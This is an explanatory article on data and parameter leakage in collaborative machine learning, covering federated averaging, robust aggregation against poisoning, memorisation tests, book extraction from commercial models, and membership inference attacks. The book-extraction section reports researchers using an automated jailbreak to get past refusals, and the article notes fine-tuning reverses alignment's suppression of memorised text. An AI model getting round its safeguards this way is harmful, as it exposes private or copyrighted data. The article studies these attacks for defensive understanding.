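# Leakage of data and parameters from machine learning models, and how privacy, model secrecy and integrity conflict in collaborative systems

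## Collaborative learning and its three security goals

A machine learning model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the model does some task well on example data. In collaborative learning, several parties contribute data or computers to train one model. The best-known form is federated learning, in which each party keeps its raw data and sends out only what it has computed from them. It suits parties whose data are too sensitive to pool, such as phone users with messages or hospitals with patient records.

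The name "federated learning" comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), in which Google researchers proposed training keyboard and photo models on phones without copying what people type and photograph to a data centre. They presented the method as an application of data minimisation, the principle that a service should collect no more than its task needs. By 2024, Google, Apple and Meta all had production systems, and Google had trained more than thirty language models for its phone keyboard this way (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, *Federated Learning in Practice*, 2024).

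Federations of hospitals are much smaller than federations of phones. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual number at five to ten participants, compared with hundreds or thousands of phones in a single round. The Cancer AI Alliance in the United States, for example, is testing eight projects on de-identified data from four cancer centres, according to Fred Hutch (2026), one of its members. Dana-Farber, another member, says the data cover over a million patients.

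How much a hospital gains by joining depends a good deal on its size. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, compared federated models with locally trained ones on data from 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. They scored each model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random patient who survived. Federation raised the average AUC by 0.06 for a small neural network but by only 0.002 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Only hospitals with fewer than 500 patients gained substantially, so a large hospital has less reason to accept the risks of taking part.

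### One round of federated averaging

Suppose five hospitals, A to E, want a model that drafts discharge summaries from clinical notes. None may share its notes with the others. They choose a server, which could belong to one of them or to a contractor, and train the model by federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. One round goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current model to all five hospitals.
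2. Each hospital trains that model on its own notes. It takes a small batch of notes, computes the gradient (the direction in which each parameter should move to reduce the model's error on the batch), takes a short step that way, and goes on to the next batch. It may pass through all its notes several times.
3. Each hospital sends the server an update, meaning either its changed parameters or the difference from the model it received.
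4. The server averages the five results, weighting each by the number of records behind it, and the average becomes the next model.

If hospital k holds n_k of the n records and ends the round with parameters w_k, the new model is w = Σ (n_k/n) · w_k. A hospital with 4,000 of 10,000 records therefore counts for 40 percent of the average. The server repeats the round until the model stops improving.

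Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks generally doesn't produce a useful network. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters, the result performed badly. When the two networks shared a starting point, the average did better on the full dataset than either network alone. Federated averaging starts all participants from the same parameters in every round. Because each participant does a lot of local training between rounds, it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than a scheme that sends one gradient at a time. In this basic form of the algorithm, all five hospitals must hold a complete copy of the current model, so nobody can keep it secret from them.

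### What leaves each party

The notes stay where they are, but several artefacts (anything that leaves a party or a model) move. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, sorts the risks by who has access to what. Applying this scheme to the five hospitals gives roughly the following.

| Artefact | Sender | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, every round | Server | All five hospitals |
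| Update | Each hospital | The server, unless cryptography hides it |
| Finished model's parameters | Server | The hospitals, and anyone who gets full control of a machine that holds them |
| Finished model's answers | Whoever runs the model | Outside users |

McMahan and colleagues warned that the updates, though only long lists of small numbers, might reveal private information. In a simple model with one parameter for each word in the vocabulary, the gradient is zero for any word that never occurs in a participant's text, so the non-zero entries show exactly which words the participant has used. They expected larger, denser networks to be harder to attack, but not safe. According to Zhao and colleagues, research up to 2018 then showed that a server could reconstruct training examples from gradients, with varying fidelity. Keeping the raw data with the participants therefore reduces exposure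 but does not guarantee privacy.

Data can also leak from the finished model. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a British government post in a series with the US standards institute NIST, uses "input privacy" for protection of the updates during training and "output privacy" for protection of the data against people who have the trained model. The two need different defences, because even if the five hospitals hid their updates perfectly, an outsider could still recover a patient's note from a finished model that had memorised it, meaning that training on the note had led the model to assign it unusually high probability.

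### Privacy, model secrecy and integrity

Privacy means limiting what others can learn about the training data and the people in it. Model secrecy, which many papers call model security, means limiting what others can learn about the model's parameters and how much of its abilities they can copy. Integrity means that malicious or faulty parties cannot corrupt the trained model or its answers.

Privacy and model secrecy are violated when information leaks out of the data or the model, whereas integrity is violated when participants introduce corruption into the system. *Robustness, Efficiency, or Privacy* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2023) makes this distinction between "leakage" and "poisoning". *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates threats that steal information from threats that impair performance. Two categories are too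 few once the model is worth stealing, because the data and the model can leak separately and the losses fall on different people.

Suppose a thief copies the finished model from hospital C, and the model has memorised a few dozen patients' notes. Secrecy has failed even if the thief never finds a single note. Privacy fails only to the extent that the thief can recover the notes, and the patients bear the harm. If the hospitals had removed the sensitive notes before training, they would still have lost their model. Publishing the weights on purpose would have left no secret to steal, but the patients would have been just as exposed. Integrity is intact because the thief changed nothing, and the hospitals' own copy still drafts the same summaries.

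### Kinds of adversary

A claim that a system is private or secure means little unless it specifies an adversary. Most work on privacy in federated learning considers an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. Daly and colleagues describe this adversary as an attacker who can store and analyse everything that reaches the server but cannot deploy new code there. An employee with access to the logs would fit this description. A malicious server is a stronger adversary because it can also tamper with the training process. It is hard for participants to know which of the two they face because, as Daly and colleagues admit, current systems offer few ways to verify what the server runs.

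The standard adversary in work on integrity is a malicious participant, usually called "Byzantine", which may send the server anything. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) allows such participants to know the whole system, including the learning algorithm, and to collude with one another. This assumption is pessimistic for a consortium of five hospitals, which have contracts and reputations. But the same definition covers crashed machines and broken data pipelines, which honest hospitals also have. A participant can also be merely curious, and study the successive models for traces of the other hospitals' patients.

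The last party is the outside user, who took no part in training and has access only to the finished model. This user may only be able to send queries and read answers, or may control a device that holds the model and read its parameters directly. Raj P V and colleagues note that an outsider can try to infer information about the data or replicate the model.

One adversary can hold several of these roles. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives the example of an adversary who sees everything on the server and also controls some of the participants. A guarantee proved only against an adversary who observes the server may weaken or fail against one who also controls participants.

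### Robust aggregation

Suppose hospital E is malicious and all five hospitals have the same number of records. For a single parameter, the four honest hospitals send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and E sends 10. The mean is 2.8, nearly three times the honest hospitals' average of 1.0.

If E knows the other updates, it can do more damage by sending −9, which brings the mean to exactly −1 and moves the parameter in the wrong direction. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved more generally that under any fixed weighted average in which every participant has a nonzero weight, one malicious participant can make the result any value it likes. Changing the weights does not help unless the server knows whose weight to set to zero.

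Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits how far a minority can move the result. The simplest is the median, the middle value after sorting. Here it is 1.0 whatever E sends. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Here it drops the 10 and the 0.9, giving about 1.03. Yin and colleagues analysed both rules, applying them to each parameter separately. To use the trimmed mean well, the server needs a good estimate of the number of attackers. If hospital D also turns malicious and sends a second 10, a server that trims one value from each end gets 4.03, while the median moves only to 1.1. If three of the five hospitals are malicious, they can control the median too.

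Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one participant's whole update instead of working parameter by parameter. With n participants, of whom up to f may be malicious, it gives each update a score: the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 updates nearest to it. With five hospitals and one attacker, the score uses the two nearest updates. Each update of 1.0 scores 0.01, the 0.9 and the 1.1 score 0.02, and the 10 scores about 160. Krum returns the update with the lowest score, which is 1.0. If the score counted every distance, two attackers could cooperate, one sending a remote value to drag the centre of all the updates away and the other submitting an update at that false centre so that Krum selects it. The proof for Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, so withstanding one attacker takes at least five hospitals.

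Krum uses only one hospital's update and discards the rest. Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. In the example, if it keeps four, it averages exactly the honest ones. MultiKrum had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) provided one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

All these rules do well here because the honest hospitals send nearly equal updates, but real hospitals' updates may differ more. If E were an honest children's hospital whose data produced an update of 10, the median and Krum would still return 1.0, and the model would learn almost nothing from E's patients. No rule based only on the updates can tell an unusual hospital from a malicious one. Bareilles and colleagues measure the resulting error as the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average, divided by the variance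 of the honest updates. They show that with f attackers among n hospitals, the worst-case value of this ratio is at least f/(n − 2f) for every possible rule. For five hospitals, this minimum is 1/3 with one attacker and 2 with two. With three attackers, no rule can bound the error.

Recruiting more hospitals has limited benefit if the malicious share stays the same. Yin and colleagues studied the easier case in which all honest participants draw their data from the same source. For a well-behaved class of learning problems, they found that no method can reduce the error below the order of (1/√N) · (α + 1/√m), where m is the number of participants, N the number of records each one holds, and α the malicious share. Increasing m shrinks the second term but not α, so if a fifth of the members are always malicious, enlarging the federation doesn't remove their contribution to the error. More records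 per hospital do reduce the damage.

These rules need a server that can compare individual updates, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that this server is reliable. A hospital that fears a curious server might ask for secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. But the server can't tell from the sum whether one of the updates is malicious. A sum of 14 could come from four honest updates that total 4 and a malicious update of 10, or from five honest updates of 2.8. Alternatively, each hospital could add random noise to its update. This is the usual route to differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much one record or person can change what an observer sees. The server could then still take a median, but Allouah and colleagues point out that a median does not cancel the noise as an average does.

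Allouah and colleagues conclude that achieving both privacy and robustness requires either sacrificing accuracy or doing a great deal of computation, at least against strong adversaries. They expect the trade-off to be less severe against weaker, more realistic ones. They do not consider model secrecy, which matters to a model owner who would rather not give every participant a copy. Can one system meet all three goals at once, and whom would the five hospitals have to trust for it to work?

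## Memorisation and extraction of training data

A trained model that has memorised a patient's note, and so assigns it unusually high probability, may never output it. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorised sequence. The five hospitals therefore need to know both how much their model has memorised and how much of that someone could extract.

A match between a model's output and its training data does not prove memorisation. A model may write "the patient was discharged home in stable condition" because thousands of notes contain that sentence, and any competent model would write it without having trained on a particular patient's record. It may also repeat something the user has just typed. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, 3,000 texts from that data and 3,000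 other texts, and asked it to repeat them. It repeated both kinds at the same rate. Testing only the training texts would have produced a high success rate that was not evidence of memorisation.

The same mistake is harder to spot in serious methods. One published method searches for a prompt that makes the model output a chosen text, and counts the text as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the text. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B passed this test on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about the shots you don't take. It also passed on a remark of similar length by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, which it can't have memorised because he made the remark in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but this method can't show that it did.

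### The probability of a sequence

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability that it will produce a whole continuation y₁, y₂, …, y_ℓ after a prompt p is the product of the steps:

q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) · q(y₂ | p, y₁) · … · q(y_ℓ | p, y₁, …, y_ℓ₋₁)

If the model gives the three tokens of "allergic to penicillin" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, it will write the phrase 36 percent of the time, which is the three probabilities multiplied together. This product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. A 50-token passage (about 38 words) appears in 61 percent of attempts if every token has a probability of 0.99. At 0.9 per token it appears about once in 200 attempts, and at 0.5 less than once in a thousand trillion.

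Anyone who has the weights can calculate this number without waiting for the model to produce the passage. They run the real text through the model and read off the probability it assigns to each token. In basic federated averaging, all five hospitals have the weights, so hospital C could do this for any text it suspects hospital A of holding. An outside user of a commercial service usually sees only the model's answers and has to estimate the number by prompting it repeatedly.

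### The matched comparison

The probability a model assigns to a text is evidence of memorisation only if it is higher than the text's predictability would explain. Cooper and colleagues set the baseline by scoring texts that the model cannot have memorised. Hospital A, for example, could test one of its notes as follows.

1. It fixes the whole procedure in advance: the model, the prompts, the way of choosing tokens and the score. For example, the prompt could be the first half of the note and the score the probability of the second half.
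2. It collects N control notes that played no part in training but otherwise resemble the candidate in source, format and length. Notes written after training ended are the natural choice.
3. It scores the candidate and all the controls in exactly the same way.
4. It counts the controls that score at least as high as the candidate and computes p = (1 + that count) / (N + 1).
5. It claims memorisation only if p is no greater than a false-positive rate that it chose before seeing any scores.

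If none of 99 controls scores as high as the candidate, p = 1/100. If three do, p = 4/100. A hospital that had chosen a false-positive rate of 1 percent could claim memorisation only in the first case.

Statisticians call this number a conformal p-value. If the model had never trained on the candidate, the candidate would be one more text of the same kind as the controls, and its score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It would therefore come first by chance one time in a hundred. This holds however the scores are distributed. With 99 controls, the hospital cannot claim a false-positive rate below 1 percent. The rate also applies to each candidate separately. If the model had trained on none of 2,000 notes and the hospital tested them all at 1 percent, the hospital should expect about 20 false alarms.

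A note that fails the test may still be in the weights in a form that this prompt does not bring out, so the test cannot measure how much it has missed. Its positive results depend on how well the controls match the candidate. If the candidate is a radiology report built from a template and the controls are free-form psychiatric notes, a low p-value may reflect only the template. Controls can also hide real memorisation. A new note used as a control may repeat a paragraph from an old note that the model has memorised, which makes the test harder to pass. For a hospital that wants reassurance, missing real memorisation is worse than a false positive.

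### Short matches and long ones

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to Wikipedia. They took 5,000 passages from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, which OLMo 2 32B had trained on, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, which it had not. They prompted the model with 50 tokens of each passage, had it always choose the most likely next token, and checked whether the 10 tokens it generated matched the passage.

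The model reproduced 7.54 percent of the endings it had trained on. The test's false-positive rate, estimated from the 2024 passages, was 1.84 percent, so about 24 percent of the apparent extractions (1.84/7.54) were false positives, though the comparison doesn't identify which ones. With 50-token endings, the model reproduced only 0.74 percent of the training passages, but the false-positive rate fell to 0.04 percent. The only false positive came from a control that turned out to contain training text.

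Longer endings give fewer matches, but each match is better evidence of memorisation. When the researchers instead scored endings by their exact probability and allowed one false positive in a thousand, the rate of memorisation above the baseline was 2.64 percent for 50-token endings and 1.06 percent for 10-token endings.

The researchers could not calculate a false-positive rate for a single book because there is no population to sample. Instead, they compared each of four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training cutoff. They first removed quotations of older text from the newer book. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which was surely in the training data. They then scored every overlapping 50-token window in both books and set the threshold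 at the highest score in the newer one.

The resulting thresholds ranged from 10⁻²¹ down to 10⁻²⁷. A probability of 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token passage corresponds to a geometric mean of about 0.29 per correct token. The procedure limited each step to the model's 40 most likely tokens, and picking from those at random would give the passage a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁰. No new prose by the same author exceeded the threshold, so an old passage that does is probably memorised.

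By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one window passed in the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. The threshold is weakly supported because it is based on one control book, and another book by the same author might have scored higher. But when the researchers raised the threshold 100,000-fold, 55.6, 46.4 and 28.4 percent of the first three books still passed.

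### Memorised text that never appears

If a model generates a passage with probability p on each attempt, the passage appears at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10⁻²¹, a 95 percent chance of seeing it requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. Cooper and colleagues calculate that this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries a second.

They therefore propose to call text "extractably memorised" only if it passes the matched comparison and would almost certainly appear within a realistic number of queries. With a budget of 100,000 queries, 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies. The model has memorised more than half of the book in addition to this, but that text does not qualify because someone using this procedure would practically never see it.

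That is some reassurance to a hospital whose model answers questions from outside, but much less to one whose partners hold the weights. The probabilities depend on how tokens are chosen as well as on the model, and a different way of choosing them can greatly change the computation needed to extract a sequence. Cooper and colleagues mention a method that recovers low-probability sequences with about as much computation as generating 20 samples. Further training can also raise the probabilities.

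### Books from commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model also train it to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages, and they filter what it returns. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested these safeguards on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking until it refused or finished, or the budget ran out. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied from the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers used a known automated attack to get past the refusals.

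They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best run on each model gave these results.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
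| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 began refusing to continue at the end of the first chapter, so its result does not show how much it had memorised. The settings also differed between models, so the table does not rank them by risk.

Thousands of consecutive words are far too many for a model to reproduce just because the text is predictable. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models completed even the first step. The measure also distinguished copying from imitation. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, although it wrote pages of plausible text with the right characters and events.

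The results do not describe books in general, because the researchers mostly chose titles that earlier work had found Llama 3.1 70B to have memorised heavily. Even so, most of their experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less, and extraction of one older romance novel, *The Duchess War*, failed on every model. A famous novel exists in many copies and excerpts across the web, whereas a patient's note might occur once in a hospital's records. The experiments therefore show that safeguards on a commercial product can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often a model memorises a text that appeared only once in its training data.

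### Does alignment training remove memorised text?

Alignment training is the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that this stage does not erase memorised text. This suggests that the hospitals could not train their model on everything and rely on alignment training to remove the memorised text afterwards.

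One study fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, continuing each model's training on a small new dataset, to expand plot summaries into full passages as a writing assistant might. It then tested the models on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. For 30 of the books, the fine-tuning data came from other works by the same author. For the other 51, it came only from the novels of Haruki Murakami, who wrote none of the 51.

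The models received a summary of each passage and wrote 100 versions of the passage. The researchers measured the share of a book's words that fell within runs of five or more words matching the models' text, excluding phrases already in the summary.

| Comparison | Average share of words matched |
|---|---|
| One book against an unrelated book | 0.90% |
| One book against a fine-tuned model's versions of an unrelated book | 11.10% |
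| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 7.36% |
| Models fine-tuned on the same author | 35.24% |
| Models fine-tuned on Murakami, tested on other authors | 48.54% |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o matched no more text than chance would explain, and its longest match was 26 words. After fine-tuning, the longest single matches exceeded 460 words.

The averages should be interpreted cautiously because they include runs of only five words, and even ten-token endings produced many false positives on Wikipedia. In the Murakami experiment, 76.6 percent of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6 percent were in runs of more than 50. By a rough calculation, these long runs cover less than 3 percent of an average book. Neither chance comparison includes the control needed for a matched comparison, which is a fine-tuned model given the summaries of a book it had never seen. These problems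 don't affect the evidence from long runs. In GPT-4o's versions of *Coraline*, runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9 percent of the whole book, which summaries alone could not produce.

The text can't have come from the fine-tuning data either, since Murakami's novels do not contain *Coraline*. Liu and colleagues used *The Handmaid's Tale* to test whether fine-tuning on any fiction teaches a model to recite. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories produced almost no long matches. Liu and colleagues suggest that Woolf's prose was almost certainly in the original training data, and that training on familiar text again reconnects a model to what it has stored. This is plausible, but the comparison uses only one test book, and the machine-written stories differ from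 Woolf's novels in more than their familiarity.

The most direct evidence on alignment comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released its weights from before and after alignment. The pre-alignment version reached 92.0 percent on the same measure, with a passage of up to 2,680 words. After alignment, the scores fell to between 10.5 and 24.5 percent. Fine-tuning on Murakami then raised them to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent.

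Alignment training therefore left a great deal of the text in the weights but made the model much less likely to output it. Fine-tuning brought back only part of the text, which could mean either that alignment training had removed some or that this particular fine-tuning failed to recover it. The low scores before fine-tuning also overstate how well the text was hidden, because the researchers had asked for a passage in an author's style, and a model could follow that instruction by writing a new one.

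For the hospitals, the result means that teaching the finished model to refuse requests for patient notes would not protect the notes from anyone who can train it further. That includes every participant with a copy, and it can also include ordinary customers, since Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini through the companies' own services without holding the weights. They also cite earlier work that found a similar effect with personal information. Removing sensitive notes before training avoids the problem, but the model then cannot learn from them.

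### Do the weights contain the work?

In November 2025 two courts ruled on whether a trained model contains a copy of its training data, and they appear to disagree. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songwriters. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports GEMA's argument that the models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word in answer to simple queries. The Munich court largely agreed on November 11. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the court was convinced the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models, and considered it irrelevant that the models stored them as probabilities and not as a plain copy.

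OpenAI relied on the text and data mining exception in German copyright law. The Munich Regional Court accepted that the exception covers copies made while preparing training data, but not the training itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*).

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London found no infringement in the UK because the image generator Stable Diffusion "does not itself store the data on which it was trained", as quoted by Liu and colleagues. They add that the court might well have decided otherwise if the evidence had shown copies of the training data in the model's weights.

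The two rulings could both be correct as findings about particular models, though they conflict if read as statements about AI models in general. GEMA could point to lyrics that ChatGPT had produced. The English judge concluded that Stable Diffusion had learned statistical patterns, and some image models may have memorised very little of a given collection. Whether a model's weights contain a copy also depends on the work, since Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *The Da Vinci Code* and almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*.

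Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* mentions token probabilities that were often close to 100 percent, so the lyrics were extractable as well as memorised, which made the case easier in that respect. The law firm CMS reports that the court thought it sufficient that the model could render the lyrics recognisably. It is unclear how that test would apply to a passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, which the model has memorised but which nobody will see without special methods. A court could reasonably say that such a passage is present in the model, or that a copy nobody can practically read is not a copy in the legal sense, and measuring the probability would not settle which reading is right.

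In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik argues that the Munich court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" by applying it to memorisation that is only a side effect of training, and so undermined the purpose of the text-mining exception. This objection is about what the law should count as reproduction, so one could accept it and still agree that the lyrics are in the weights.

Neither November ruling is final. Ahmed and colleagues described the Munich decision as under appeal in January 2026. Later that year Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. In July 2026 the Munich court repeated its view and ordered the music generator Suno to pay damages, Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema*. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards detail but still counts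 as a copy, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has also suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from Gemini. Liability for answers would not by itself settle whether the weights are a copy. Whether they are matters because copyright is territorial. Liu and colleagues argue that if the weights contain copies, a developer who trained a model lawfully in one country could still infringe by distributing it in another.

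### Claude's CRISPR-like finding

It is much harder to tell whether a model has reproduced someone's unpublished idea than whether it has reproduced a book, because the book's text is available for comparison. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running on its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system similar to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes.

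CNN (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than the company disclosed. Anthropic said that Claude does not train on users' conversations and that the company's biologists have no access to them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026).

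If Anthropic is right about the training data, Claude cannot have memorised the work from those conversations. Agreement between the findings is weak evidence of memorisation anyway, because two teams that search nature for the same kind of system can find the same one, just as two models can complete a predictable sentence in the same way.

Training records could rule out memorisation if they showed that the September version of Claude finished training before the Copenhagen team shared its work, or that the work appears nowhere in the data. Without such records, outsiders with suitable access could test whether that version gives the protein sequences in the Copenhagen work higher probability than comparable unpublished sequences that nobody had shared with Claude. Sequences suit this test because, unlike scientific ideas, they have a fixed wording. The test would not work on later versions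 if they had trained on the published announcement. A higher probability would suggest that Claude had trained on the sequences, but would not show how they got into the data. Finding no difference would not rule out training on them.

Anthropic could also repeat the search, with the same instructions, using a model that cannot have seen the work. If that model found the system again, independent discovery would be more credible, provided that the instructions did not point to the answer. Mestre suspects that they did. If people told the agents where to look, part of the finding came from the prompt. This would show up in the complete logs of what people told the agents and when, but not in any test of the weights.

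## Membership inference and differential privacy

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. The answer is a single bit, which hardly matters for a model trained on Wikipedia but can reveal something private about a patient, even if the model never outputs any of the patient's notes. For example, if hospital A trains a model only on files from its addiction clinic, anyone who learns that a person's file was in the training data learns that this person was a patient there.

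The attacker generally needs a copy of the record, or something close to it, because the attack works by checking how the model responds to it. The attacker can still learn something new. For example, an insurer or a relative might have a patient's referral letter, which doesn't show whether the patient ever went to the clinic. Finding that the clinic's model was trained on the letter could suggest that the patient did. Patients can also use the same test if they suspect that a hospital trained a model on their notes without permission.

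### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on the record, which for a language model is the average of −log(probability) over the record's tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attacker guesses that the record was in the training set if its loss is below some threshold. As in tests for memorisation, this guess can be wrong because some text is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it.

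Stronger attacks therefore calibrate the loss. The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, does it with reference models that the attacker trains:

1. The attacker collects data like the target model's, including the candidate record, and trains many reference models, each on a random half. About half of them will have trained on the candidate.
2. The attacker computes the candidate's loss on every reference model. This gives one distribution of losses for models that trained on it and another for models that did not.
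3. The attacker computes the loss on the target model and divides its probability under the first distribution by its probability under the second.
4. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the attacker says "member".

Suppose the reference models that trained on a note have an average loss of 2.2 on it and the others average 2.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If both distributions are bell curves and the target model's loss is 2.1, that loss is e³, or about 20, times more likely if the target model trained on the note than if it didn't.

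The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack labels as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it labels as members. A more lenient threshold raises both. AUC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. An AUC near 0.5 does not rule out serious harm to a few people. For example, an attack that identifies 2 percent of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an AUC of only 0.51. Researchers therefore also report the TPR at a low FPR, often 1 percent.

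### Pretrained models

LiRA requires training dozens of models, which is expensive for large language models. For years it was therefore unclear whether membership inference worked poorly on language models because the attacks were weak or because the models leak little. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture on web text, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Most of the attacks used 128 reference models.

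LiRA had limited success. When the researchers trained each model once on the amount of text that a standard rule recommends for its size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model had an AUC of 0.553. Going from 128 to 256 reference models improved the attack by only 0.2 percent. Many decisions about individual examples were also close to random, and could change if the training data came in a different order.

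Training repeatedly on the same data made the attack much stronger. Against a model with 140 million parameters, the attack's AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the training data to 0.797 after ten. Against a smaller model, the AUC was 0.744 after two passes through half the data, compared with 0.620 after one pass through all of it, although both versions processed the same amount of text.

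These conditions favour the attacker, who knows the target's architecture, can draw on the same pool of data and has the compute for 128 training runs. An attacker with fewer resources or less knowledge should do worse against the same models. The results are weaker evidence about today's much larger models. Model size had no consistent effect on leakage when the training data grew in proportion, but larger models leaked more when the amount of data was fixed. Some earlier papers had reported AUCs of about 0.8, but Hayes and colleagues point out that those papers used texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and texts from after it as non-members. An attack can then succeed by detecting how old a text is. Poor matching between the two groups of texts can spoil a test for memorisation in the same way.

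### Fine-tuned models

The five hospitals would probably fine-tune an existing model on their notes instead of training one from scratch. The original model is often public, so an attacker can use it as a reference model. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026) describes an attack that runs the candidate note through both models and selects the 20 to 30 tokens with the lowest probabilities under the fine-tuned model. The score is the share of these "hard" tokens that have a higher probability under the fine-tuned model than under the original.

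Fine-tuning on clinical notes improves a model's predictions of clinical language generally, so improvement on easy tokens is weak evidence of membership. Improvement on hard tokens, such as those in an unexpected symptom or an odd phrase, is more informative. In one comparison, predictions improved for about 91 percent of the hard tokens in members and 70 percent in non-members.

One test of the hard-token attack used Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned for one pass on about 79,000 synthetic clinical notes. The attack had to distinguish those notes from an equal number of others. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it identified 12.42 percent of the members, about twice as many as the best of seven older attacks. It found a larger share, 42.5 percent, at the same false positive rate on a different set of 15,000 notes and a smaller Llama model, where a newer attack found 46.9 percent. On the 70-billion-parameter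 version of Llama 3.1, one of the older attacks did better than the hard-token attack.

The attack needs the probabilities of individual tokens and a reference model that uses the same tokenizer. With a mismatched reference model, it did little better than guessing. Any of the five hospitals could run it with its copy of the shared model and a download of the original.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset is likely to leak more than pretraining. One note among 15,000 has far more influence than one web page among billions, and developers often go through a small dataset several times. Fine-tuning also comes last, and Hayes and colleagues found that records seen late in training were more exposed. A small dataset does not by itself increase leakage, though. When they trained models from scratch for a single pass, the attack was strongest with about a million examples and weaker with far fewer,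 probably because the models trained on fewer examples had barely learned anything. Fine-tuning starts with a model that has already learned the language, so the training can fit the details of the notes.

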